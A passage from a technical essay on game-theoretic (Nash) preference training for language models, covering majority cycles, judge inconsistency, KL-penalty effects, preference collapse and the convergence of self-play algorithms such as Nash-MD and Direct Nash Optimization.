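Another of the paper's calculations is more informative when there are a few distinct positions and a large population. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. That figure still depends on treating every division of opinion as equally plausible.

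### Cycles in real data

Elections provide the largest body of evidence about majorities among people. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a majority cycle in any of them. Liu and colleagues cite a documented cycle in a large electorate, but cycles seem to be very rare in elections.

One explanation is that political opinions have structure. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if positions lie along a line, and everyone likes a position less the further it is from their own in either direction, the median person's favourite beats every alternative. A Nash policy therefore always gives the median position on such a question, however many people hold views on either side. Language model responses can also differ in tone, length, accuracy and caution, so cycles can arise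 in more ways. The polls are therefore a reason not to assume that cycles are common, but they don't show how common cycles are for language models.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows that conflicting criteria can produce cycles. The paper compares language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and treats measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters. It finds at least one cycle in 51 subjects. A high count is easy to reach, because the search covers every combination of three measurements out of six and counts a subject if it finds a single cycle anywhere. The paper also does not check whether the cycle is at the top. Conflicting criteria could still produce cycles among people, if some users care most about accuracy, others about brevity and others about warmth.

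Datasets of "cyclic preferences" over actual responses exist, but researchers built them to contain cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates each response separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changes the criterion from one comparison to the next. Response A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. This yields four test sets of 216 to 363 examples, which can show whether a preference model can represent a cycle, but not how often people's preferences form one.

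*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds similar sets and adds a response that beats everything in the cycle, as y₄ does above. Preference models trained on this data first learn which response dominates, raising their accuracy from 50% to 75%, and only then learn the cycle. One type of model with too few internal dimensions never learns it. A preference model can thus miss a cycle, and if that cycle is at the top, a policy trained on that model may not mix.

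*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models acting as judges have inconsistent preferences. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared the answers of three models at a time to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality and on 8% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions in every case.

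A judge that tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. GPT-3.5-Turbo comes close to that rate. Xu and colleagues found that the order of presentation affected its choices on more than 96% of instructions, and they suspect that it often could not tell the answers apart. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles, even on instructions where order made no difference, so position bias does not explain all of them. Both judges are now old, and GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent than GPT-3.5-Turbo. But better reasoning may not remove the cycles, because asking the judges to reason before choosing reduced the order effect and increased the number of cycles.

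All of these cycles come from a single judge's inconsistent preferences. A Nash policy trained on such preferences can mix on prompts where no two people disagree. Averaging over prompts, as a leaderboard does, would hide these cycles. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, using both orders of presentation. But a Nash policy has a separate equilibrium for each prompt, so the relevant measure is the rate of cycles per prompt.

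Telling disagreement from noise takes repeated measurement. If the same judge changes its answer when it sees the pair again or in the other order, the cycle may be noise. If individual people give stable rankings and the majority cycle persists as more of them take part, it reflects disagreement. Close margins require many judges. With 100 people judging a pair, the standard error of the share is five percentage points, and distinguishing 51% from 50% at two standard errors takes about 10,000 people. None of the studies above runs these checks on people's preferences over a language model's responses, so the share of prompts on which a Nash policy would mix because of real disagreement remains unknown. The election evidence suggests the share could be small.

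### Errors in a learned preference model

Training uses an estimate of the preference matrix, and the estimate will contain errors. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, studied how much the entries can change before the equilibrium loses its main properties. They replace each share t with a payoff Ψ(t), which the trained model tries to maximize and its opponent to minimize. For payoffs that do not jump at one half, a game will always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, and always mix when there is none, exactly when two conditions hold:

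Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t below ½,

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) for every t.

The first condition requires a lower payoff for losing a majority than for a tie. The second requires the payoffs for a pair of responses, taken in both orders, to average at least the payoff for a tie. Together they rule out a pure equilibrium when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose the trained model always answered *w* at equilibrium. The second condition guarantees that it could get at least Ψ(½) by copying its opponent's policy, so its equilibrium payoff must be at least Ψ(½). But some response beats *w*, and the opponent could push the payoff below Ψ(½) by switching to that response.

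If the second condition holds with equality, the policy also stays inside the Smith set. Many payoffs qualify, including the log-odds log(t / (1 − t)), which turns the game into ordinary reward maximization when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In the 35/40/25 example, switching to log-odds changes the mixture from 50, 30 and 20% to 52, 29 and 19%. In general, no smooth payoff of this kind can make the probabilities match a chosen target.

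Shi and colleagues apply this to learned preference models by treating the model's estimate as a transformed version of the true share. Errors in the size of a majority change the mixture's probabilities, but they cannot create or remove mixing as long as every majority keeps its direction and the second condition holds. Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that game-based training is robust.

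That reassurance doesn't hold for close contests. In the four-response table, 51% of people prefer y₄ to y₃. Suppose a preference model estimates 49% instead and gets everything else right. According to the model, y₄ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₄, so there is no Condorcet winner. The three-cycle rule then gives y₃ a probability of 50% and y₂ and y₄ 25% each. A two-point error in one pair turns a pure policy into a mixed one that gives the true winner, y₄, only a quarter of the time. Someone who measured only output diversity would count this as a success.

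An order effect can also remove a mixture that should be there. Many preference models read two responses in sequence and estimate the share of people who prefer the first, and Shi and colleagues note that several models in use do not guarantee that the estimates for the two orders add up to one. For example, suppose three responses form a cycle with 60–40 majorities, and a fourth response, *z*, loses to each of them by 49 to 51. The trained model's answer always comes first, and the preference model underrates it by five points when it compares two different responses in the cycle and by two points when it compares one of them with *z*. Against an opponent who mixes evenly over the cycle, each response in the cycle has an estimated win rate of (50 + 55 + 35) / 3, or 46.7%, while *z* has 47%. The trained model's only equilibrium policy is then to answer *z* every time, even though *z* loses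 to each of the other three responses.

The remedy is to query the preference model in both orders and average its estimate for one response with one minus its estimate for the other. In this example, averaging restores 60–40 in the cycle and 49–51 for *z*, so the equilibrium is again an even mixture of the three responses in the cycle. Averaging makes each pair of estimates add up to one, but it cannot correct the model when it is wrong about which response the majority prefers.

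## Separating the effect of the game from the effect of the KL penalty

The Condorcet-winner test applies to the game without a KL penalty. Developers usually keep the penalty, and a model trained on the penalized game gives several different answers even when one of them is a clear Condorcet winner. A model trained on a penalized reward also gives varied answers. Variety is therefore not evidence that the game caused it, because the penalty alone could have.

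### The two penalized solutions

Without a KL penalty, each percentage point of probability moved from a lower-scoring response to a higher-scoring one raises the expected reward by the same amount, so maximizing reward continues until the policy collapses. With the penalty, each further point moved adds more to the penalty than the last, and the rate of increase grows without limit as the lower-scoring response's probability approaches zero. The best policy therefore keeps that probability above zero.

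To find where it stops, consider how fast the objective changes as the probability of a response y increases:

r(y) − τ [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1]

At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response. If it were not, shifting probability from a response with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

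π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / τ)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the right-hand values by their sum gives the probabilities. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the original policy with an exponential tilt towards reward.

The game has a similar solution. Suppose the opponent's policy π′ is fixed. A player's win rate against π′ is again an average over that player's responses, with the win rate P(y ≻ π′) in place of the score r(y). The opponent's own penalty does not depend on what the player does, so it drops out. The best reply is therefore proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π′) / τ). At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, which must be a best reply to itself:

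π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ)

Because π appears on both sides of this equation, we have to solve for it. By the uniqueness result of Munos and colleagues, there is exactly one solution for each τ above zero.

Both policies give positive probability to every response that the reference policy might give. In both, two responses with the same score, or the same win rate against the policy, keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference policy, whatever the value of τ. For a story request with hundreds of equally popular answers, the regularized Nash policy is identical to the reference policy, so all of its variety comes from there.

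### A 51–49 split under both methods

Suppose a prompt has two responses, 51% of people prefer *a* to *b*, and the reference policy gives each half the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this split to show that a model trained on reward without a penalty would always give *a*, even though 49% of people prefer *b*. The unpenalized Nash policy would also always give *a*, because *a* is a Condorcet winner.

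With the penalty, both methods give *b* some probability. In the game, against an opponent who answers *a*, *a* wins 50% of the time and *b* wins 49%. Against an opponent who answers *b*, *a* wins 51% and *b* wins 50%. The advantage of *a* is always one percentage point, so the odds of *a* over *b* in the regularized Nash policy are exp(0.01/τ). The Bradley-Terry reward for *a* exceeds that for *b* by log(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, so the odds in the reward policy are exp(0.04/τ).

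| τ | Nash policy's probability of *a* | Reward policy's probability of *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At τ = 0.01, Nash training gives the minority's answer 27% of the time and reward training gives it 2%. There is no cycle here, and the whole difference comes from the units in which the two methods measure an advantage. Someone who compared the methods only at this τ could mistake the difference for strong evidence that the game protects minority preferences.

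### Why equal τ is an unequal penalty

A Bradley-Terry reward difference is the log-odds of the preference share. Near an even split, log-odds rise four times as fast as the share, so a lead of 0.01 in win rate becomes a lead of 0.04 in reward. The penalty is in the same units for both methods, so at equal τ it constrains the Nash policy about four times as strongly. With τ set to 0.04 for reward training and 0.01 for Nash training, both methods give the preferred response a probability of 73%.

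No single conversion factor works for every prompt. When preferences split 90–10, the reward difference is 2.2 and the win-rate difference is 0.4, a ratio of 5.5, and the ratio grows as people come closer to agreement. If 99% of people prefer *a*, the reward policy practically never answers *b*, but a Nash policy with τ = 0.1 still does so about 0.7% of the time, and that kind of variety is hard to count as a benefit.

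Switching the game's payoff to log-odds, as Shi and colleagues considered, confirms that units are the cause, because it changes only the payoff's scale and leaves the competition the same. On the 51–49 prompt, two players competing for log-odds at τ = 0.01 would both answer *a* 98% of the time.

A fair comparison therefore matches a quantity that means the same for both methods, such as the divergence from the reference policy. At τ = 0.01, the reward policy has moved much further from the reference than the Nash policy, with a divergence of 0.60 against 0.11 in natural-log units. With only two responses, policies that shift toward the same response and have the same divergence are identical, so matching the divergence removes the difference between the methods. Matching the win rate against a common opponent also removes it in this example.

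Comparing runs at equal τ can mislead even when both use the same method, because the effect of τ depends on the reference policy. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calculates the τ that would make 90% of outputs correct when the reward is one for correct answers and zero for incorrect ones. It is 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman suggests specifying the target rate of correct answers instead of τ, since that rate means the same thing for every starting model.

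Munos and colleagues caution that Nash and reward training are hard to compare fairly, because one relies on a learned preference model and the other on a learned reward model, and the two models may differ in quality. They present their summarization experiments as a demonstration that Nash training is practical, not as proof that it is better.

### Where the game itself sustains variety

The cycle in the 35/40/25 example behaves differently. The table lists the probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c*, starting from a reference policy that outputs each a third of the time.

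| τ | Reward policy | Regularized Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 / 40 / 29% | 33 / 35 / 32% |
| 0.1 | 6 / 91 / 3% | 37 / 41 / 22% |
| 0.01 | 0 / 100 / 0% | 49 / 32 / 19% |
| towards 0 | 0 / 100 / 0% | 50 / 30 / 20% |

In the reward policy, the lead of *b* over *a* is fixed at about 0.27, so dividing it by an ever smaller τ makes the odds grow without bound. In the game, each response's win rate depends on the policy. When the policy puts too much probability on *b*, *a* wins more often, which moves the policy back away from *b*. The differences in win rate shrink along with τ, so their ratio to τ approaches a limit. At τ = 0.01, for example, the win rates of *a* and *c* against the policy differ by only 0.9 percentage points, and the odds between them are about 2.6 to 1.

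Matching the divergence at a single setting does not reveal this. When the reference policy is uniform, a policy's divergence from it depends only on how evenly the policy spreads its probability, as measured by Shannon entropy, so two policies with equal divergence are equally varied by definition. A reward policy with τ of about 0.41 has the same divergence as the 50/30/20 Nash policy, 0.07, but favours a different response. It gives *b* about 51% of the time, *a* 26% and *c* 22%.

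The difference appears when both methods train with a weaker penalty. The reward policy's divergence climbs to 1.10, its maximum, as all the probability moves to *b*, while the Nash policy's divergence levels off at 0.07. A developer can therefore test where a model's variety comes from by repeating the training at several values of τ. If the variety keeps falling towards a single answer as the penalty weakens, the penalty was maintaining it. If the variety levels off instead, the game may be the source.

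This test works only if τ goes low enough. On the 51–49 prompt, a Nash policy doesn't answer *a* 99% of the time until τ falls to about 0.002, so someone who stopped at 0.01 could mistake a slow collapse for a stable mixture. When answers are exactly tied, the mixture also levels off, at the reference policy's proportions, so the test also needs a check for a cycle at the top of the preference matrix.

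Matching win rates is harder in a cycle because they depend on the opponent. The reward policy, which always answers *b*, beats the uniform reference policy 55% of the time. The Nash policy, the 50/30/20 mixture, wins 50% of the time against the reference policy, as it does against every policy over these three responses. Against its strongest opponent, which always answers *a*, the reward policy wins only 40% of the time, while the Nash policy still wins 50%. Many evaluations report a win rate against the reference policy, and in a cycle this measure favours the model that has collapsed to one response.

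### Preference collapse and the matching regularizer

So far the reference policy has been uniform, but no real model is uniform. In both penalized solutions, the reference policy's odds multiply the odds that come from people's preferences. If the reference policy gives *b* nine times as often as *a*, then at τ = 1 both a reward-trained model and a Nash-trained model give the majority's answer, *a*, only 10% of the time.

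Xiao and colleagues identified this bias in reward training in 2024. They used the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the reference policy almost never gives one of two responses and the trained model therefore fails to reflect the preferences of people who favor it. A perfectly accurate reward does not help, because the bias comes from the penalty. Replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from the same broad family does not help either, and stopping training early only reduces the bias.

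They also found that extreme reference odds are common. When they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, its relative probabilities for the two were very often close to zero or one, while the reward model's predicted shares were much more even. They suspect length is part of the reason, since a long response is usually far less probable than a short one, even if it takes the same position. The result is about individual strings, so it does not show that the model almost never expresses one of two opinions.

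Their remedy was to choose a different target and work backwards to the penalty that produces it. The target, *preference matching*, gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). With two responses this equals the share of people who prefer each, so a 51–49 split in preferences produces a 51–49 split in answers. To find the right penalty, suppose training maximizes the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) for some unknown function R. By the same reasoning as before, the optimum satisfies

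r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant.

For the target policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant, so R(π) + π R′(π) must equal −log π plus a constant. The left side is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂ / π.

The constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect the optimum because the terms containing them average to the same total for every policy. The remaining term is the average of −log π, which is Shannon entropy. Preference matching therefore means maximizing reward plus entropy, with entropy given a weight of exactly one. This is the same as maximizing reward with a KL penalty with τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, so the top row of each table above shows the matched result for reward training. For the cycle, that result is 31/40/29, which reflects the Bradley-Terry scores but not the cyclic preferences.

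A uniform reference policy over strings also causes problems. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, and almost every string it could produce is gibberish. Each of these strings may get very little probability, but together they get a great deal. Xiao and colleagues found that direct matching raised the perplexity of OPT-1.3B, which is higher for unnatural text, from about 7 to more than 2,300. The perplexity of Llama-2-7B rose only from 5.5 to 7.2. Even among sensible strings, the target depends on how many ways an answer can be phrased. Adding an exact copy of *a* to the 51–49 prompt would raise the total probability of *a* from 51% to about 68%.

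They solved the gibberish problem with a conditional version, which applies the matching term only where the reference policy's probability exceeds a threshold and keeps the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. To test it, they drew two responses for each prompt and measured how far the trained model's relative probabilities for the pair were from the reward model's predicted shares, with zero meaning a perfect match.

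| Model | Standard training | Conditional matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.16 | 0.68 |

These are reductions of 29% and 41%, but the models remain far from a match. Llama's output also became less varied, with lower entropy than under standard training in all nine matching runs reported. In the run with a score of 1.57, entropy was 0.79, against 1.05 for standard training, and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Length strongly affects a response's probability, so such a large change makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement reflects a fairer balance of opinions.

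### Later explanations of collapse

Much of the work since 2025 concerns tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where models still lose variety even though training often includes a KL penalty. Researchers have proposed two explanations. One is that the target policy is already concentrated, and the other is that training produces a policy more concentrated than its target.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself causes the collapse. In the optimal policy for KL-penalized reward, a small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores 0.1 higher. At a penalty weight of τ = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the higher-scoring response becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as probable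 as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³. Even perfect training would not remove this effect, because it would produce exactly that policy. The regularized Nash policy has the same exponential form, so a lead of 0.1 in win rate has the same effect at the same τ, unless a cycle in the preferences shrinks the lead.

A KL penalty does not always prevent mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that it does, based on a correct proof that the penalty leaves every response with some probability. But a probability of 10⁻⁴³ satisfies that proof, and nobody will ever see a response that rare. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that the combined probability of all other strategies falls below any chosen positive level once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to τ. The same holds for a penalty based on the Jensen-Shannon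 divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

Results with tied rewards are harder to explain by the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either "1" or "2" at random, with equal reward for both. The penalized optimum keeps the two answers in their original proportions, so both should survive. Across several values of τ and repeated runs, all but one run ended with a single answer, usually "1", which the original model already favoured. The optimum's skew toward "1" explains the direction of the drift, but not why the other answer nearly disappeared.

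Dymetman offers two reasons why training might miss its target. First, the model may be unable to represent it. In a toy example with nine correct sequences, a model that conditioned only on the previous symbol put 99.6% of its probability on one of them when τ was very small, although other settings of the same model came much closer to the target. Spreading probability over all nine in the right proportions is harder to learn than producing the same one every time. Second, a model that could represent the target still collapsed at small τ, because the early steps of training pushed it towards a single sequence. Starting training from a solution for a moderate τ greatly reduced this collapse.

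*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* is the closest to a reply to GX-Chen and colleagues. It cites their work but attributes mode collapse to the way the reward term updates the policy. Each answer's update is proportional to both its current probability and its advantage over the average reward. If "1" and "2" are both correct, the more common one grows faster while the model still makes mistakes, and its lead is self-reinforcing. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) isolates the reward term by studying collapse without a KL penalty.

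Researchers also disagree about whether the form of the penalty matters. The usual form averages over the trained policy's responses, while the alternative, forward KL, averages over the reference policy's. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) treats the usual form as a neglected cause of lost diversity and proposes replacing it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) argues that training with the usual form increasingly favours a few high-reward responses as τ shrinks, even when the target is diverse. In response to the general view that the usual form reduces diversity, GX-Chen and colleagues show that both forms can have diverse or concentrated optima, depending on τ, the rewards and the reference policy. These positions are compatible if the form of the penalty matters mainly when the model falls short of its optimum, as it does in Dymetman's example.

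The proposed remedies all change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good answers that the reference policy rarely gives, just enough to make all good answers equally likely. In the "1" or "2" task, many runs then gave both answers almost equally often. The gains were smaller on creative prompts, where the average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.96 with GRPO, a standard reward-based algorithm, to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the form of the penalty. A measure of difference in meaning did not improve. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each answer's reward by how often the model gives that answer, which makes the answers' probabilities proportional to their original rewards.

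*MaD-RL* (2026) goes furthest by taking the desired proportions as an input. It groups responses into categories, counts how often the model produces each, and rewards the categories that fall short of their target share. Using categories avoids the problem of counting strings, but someone has to define them and choose the shares. Nash training doesn't let a developer set the proportions, so a developer who wants 51% of answers to take one side and 49% the other needs a matching method.

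## Checking that training ends at the mixture

The equilibria calculated so far are targets, and training may not end at them. With many algorithms, the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the Nash policy, but the last policy may not. Developers normally keep the last policy, which can be almost deterministic.

### Circling the equilibrium

The simplest such algorithm is *multiplicative weights*. At each step it increases the probability of responses that do well against the current policy:

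π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

The learning rate η sets the step size. The table applies this rule to the 35/40/25 example, whose Nash policy is 50% *a*, 30% *b* and 20% *c*. Training starts from a uniform policy with η = 4, so if one response's win rate is ten percentage points higher than another's, one step raises its odds relative to the other by about 49%. The "best opponent" columns give the win rate of the strongest reply, which is 50% at the equilibrium.

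| Steps | Current policy (*a* / *b* / *c*) | Best opponent | Average of earlier policies | Best opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 / 23 / 5% | 55% | 42 / 43 / 14% | 52% |
| 20 | 22 / 18 / 60% | 63% | 53 / 28 / 19% | 51% |
| 30 | 47 / 53 / 0% | 55% | 42 / 38 / 20% | 51% |
| 40 | 94 / 2 / 4% | 63% | 51 / 34 / 15% | 51% |
| 50 | 6 / 10 / 83% | 70% | 52 / 27 / 20% | 51% |

A developer who stopped training after 40 steps would have a model that nearly always answers *a*, while one who stopped after 50 would have a model that nearly always answers *c*. The preferences don't change during training, and the policy averaged over training steps stays close to the Nash policy.

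In this example, each step changes the logarithm of the odds of *a* over *c* by 2(π_t(*b*) − 0.30). So *a* gains on *c* whenever *b* is above its equilibrium share, and by the time *b* has fallen back to 30%, *a* has overshot. Adding up the changes over T steps gives

average probability of *b* = 0.30 + (total change in log odds) / 2T.

After 40 steps the log odds have risen from zero to 3.1, so the average is 0.30 + 3.1/80, or about 34%. The swings widen more slowly than the number of steps grows, so the average still approaches 30%.

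A smaller learning rate slows the outward spiral but does not stop it. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) reports that multiplicative weights drifts towards policies that almost never use at least one of the responses, even when the equilibrium uses every response. One of the paper's theorems does not apply to ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but the table shows the same drift in a similar game.

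Sampling makes the problem worse. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies two players who learn from each other's randomly drawn moves, with fixed learning rates. Sampled updates push the players away from the equilibrium on average, even if they start there, whereas exact updates would leave them there. In the long run they spend almost all their time on nearly pure strategies, although their time-averaged strategies still approach an approximate equilibrium. The theorem covers two separate learners, so it does not directly apply to a single language model that plays against itself, but such a model also learns from sampled responses.

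### Deploying the average

Swamy and colleagues proved that the average of the policies from self-play is an approximate equilibrium. They add that a weighted average of policies is itself a policy, so in principle a single policy can replace the collection. For a language model, though, the average is over the probabilities of whole responses, and averaging the networks' parameters does not generally produce it. The direct way to deploy the average policy is to keep every checkpoint, draw one at random for each request, and use it for the entire response. Choosing a new checkpoint for each token would give a different distribution.

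Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, consider it impractical to store and run multiple checkpoints. Fifty checkpoints of a model with eight billion parameters would take about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. But many practical runs have only three rounds, and developers who train small adapters instead of the full network need little storage for each round.

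With so few rounds, however, the theory provides almost no information about the average policy. In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) bound the *duality gap*, which here equals the best opponent's win rate minus its loss rate. After T steps of ordinary self-play with a suitable learning rate, the average policy's gap is at most 4√(D/T), where D is the largest divergence any policy can have from the starting policy. For three responses and a uniform start, D is log 3. It then takes about 44,000 steps for the bound to fall to 0.02, which means that the best opponent wins at most 51% of the time. After three steps, the bound is 2.4, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed one.

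In their summarization experiments, Munos and colleagues tested a kind of averaging that takes less compute, a running average of the model's weights. The averaged model beat the final model 66% of the time in the run with the slower-moving average and 48% in the other run. These win rates don't measure whether the models played mixed strategies.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed their main algorithm, Nash-MD, so that the final policy converges. Each step has three parts.

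First, the algorithm mixes the current policy with the reference policy by multiplying powers of their probabilities:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

This *geometric mixture* moves the current policy slightly towards the reference. Second, the algorithm finds each response's win rate against the mixture. Third, it applies a multiplicative-weights update, starting from the mixture instead of from the current policy:

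π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m_t))

For example, with a uniform reference policy, η = 4 and τ = 0.1, mixing with the reference softens the policy from step 40 of the table from 94/2/4 to 79/8/12. Against this mixture, *c* wins 60% of the time, *a* 49% and *b* 45%, so the update gives 75/7/18. Plain multiplicative weights would have given 91/2/7. The pull towards the reference shrinks every swing in the log odds by a fixed share, here 40%, which can make the policy spiral inward instead of outward.

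The learning rate still has to be small enough for the penalty. At τ = 0.01 and η = 4, the penalty shrinks a swing by only 4% per step, while the update enlarges it by almost 6%, so the policy keeps circling. In this example, η must be below about 2.8 for the policy to settle.

The convergence proof balances the same two effects. Let K_t be the divergence of the regularized Nash policy from the current policy. Munos and colleagues show that

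K_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η_t τ) K_t + 2η_t²

where the first term reflects the pull and the second is the most that a finite step can add. Large steps bring the policy in quickly but leave a large error, so the learning rate has to fall over time. With η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), repeated use of the inequality gives

K_T ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

This bound falls below one after 800 steps at τ = 0.1 and after 80,000 steps at τ = 0.01. A bound of one is not very informative here, because the uniform starting policy in the running example already has a divergence of only 0.07. At τ = 0.01, the bound takes more than a million steps to fall below that starting value.

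Convergence can be much faster than this worst case. In the running example, with τ = 0.01 and a constant learning rate of 1, Nash-MD closes about 0.6% of the remaining distance per step once it is close, so a thousand steps are enough. But it converges to the regularized Nash policy, which at τ = 0.1 is 37/41/22 rather than 50/30/20.

The theorem also assumes that the policy is a table with one entry for every possible response. A language model cannot compute the normalizing factor for a mixture over whole responses. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that Nash-MD in practice approximates the mixture one token at a time. In their summarization experiments, Munos and colleagues also gave the reference a fixed weight in the opponent's mixture, whereas in the theorem that weight shrinks during training. Weights from 0.125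 to 0.375 gave the highest win rates. At a weight of one, the opponent is the reference policy, so training finds a best reply to it rather than an equilibrium.

### What the other methods guarantee

Several methods penalize only departures from the previous policy. This keeps each step small but does not keep the final policy near any fixed policy. Swamy and colleagues' SPO and Wu and colleagues' SPPO are two such methods, and their guarantees are for the average policy. *RSPO* (2025) adds a reference penalty to SPPO because the policy can otherwise drift far from the reference over several rounds.

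Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset et al., 2024) makes the same kind of update. Its equilibrium guarantee is for a uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds, as *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda et al., 2026) explains.

Wang and colleagues' method, Magnetic Preference Optimization, reaches the original equilibrium by solving a series of games, each with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The solution to each game becomes the reference for the next. Wang and colleagues prove that if each game is solved exactly, the divergence from the original equilibrium shrinks every round. In the running example with τ = 0.1, the first round gives 37/41/22 and the second 44/40/16, and the divergence falls from 0.07 at the start to 0.04 and then 0.02. In practice they replace the reference after a fixed number of steps, because it is hard to tell when a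 language model has solved the current game.

*Optimistic* methods use the last set of win rates to predict the next, so the policy can adjust before it overshoots. Zhang and colleagues show that this reduces the bound on the average policy's gap to 4√D/T. By that bound, reaching a gap of 0.02 in the three-response example takes about 210 steps instead of 44,000. However, their algorithm outputs the last policy, not the average. They note that an earlier proof that the last policy converges relied on a penalty for moving away from the reference, and that the result may not hold without one.

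*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final policy converges under an optimistic form of multiplicative weights with no reference penalty. At the learning rate in the table above, a policy near the equilibrium would reduce its distance from the equilibrium by about 7% per step with this method, whereas the ordinary method increases that distance.

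| Method | Policy with the guarantee | Penalty towards | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | average | previous policy | original |
| SPPO | average | previous policy | original |
| Direct Nash Optimization | average | previous policy | original |
| Nash-MD | final | reference | regularized |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | final | previous policy and a periodically replaced reference | original |
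| Optimistic method of Zhang and colleagues | average | previous policies | original |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | final | previous policy | original, if some equilibrium uses every response |

The condition in the last row is a serious limitation. The three-response cycle meets it, but adding the response *d* from earlier, which loses to the equilibrium mixture, breaks it. A language model can produce countless strings that no equilibrium would use. The guaranteed speed also depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability, so making the rarest response ten times rarer can make guaranteed convergence a thousand times slower. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also cite a result that, for a broad class of methods including theirs, the final policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even with two possible actions.

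If there are several equilibria, the method approaches the one closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. From a uniform start, this is the most varied equilibrium. So if many stories are equally popular, training that followed the theory exactly would keep the starting variety, and any collapse must come from departing from the theory.

### Direct Nash Optimization in practice

Tsai and colleagues' 2026 paper describes an independent re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization, based on experiments from 2024. In the theoretical version, training starts from a uniform distribution over all responses, and each round computes the win rate of every response against the current policy. The practical version samples five responses per prompt and adds one from a stronger teacher model, usually GPT-4o. The teacher rates all six from 0 to 6, and the model trains on pairs of responses with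 clearly different ratings.

Over three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. The practical method can therefore raise scores, although GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent. There are several reasons to doubt that it also finds a mixed equilibrium.

The theorem applies to a mixture of policies, but developers keep a single checkpoint. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments tests the mixture. They also divide the prompts into three separate sets, one per round, so the model gets fresh samples for any given prompt only once. The theory requires repeated updates for the same prompt, so in practice any effect of repetition depends on what the model carries over from other prompts.

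The ratings also replace pairwise preferences with one score per response, which rules out cycles before training on those pairs begins. Tsai and colleagues say they did not test how the method handles cyclic preferences.

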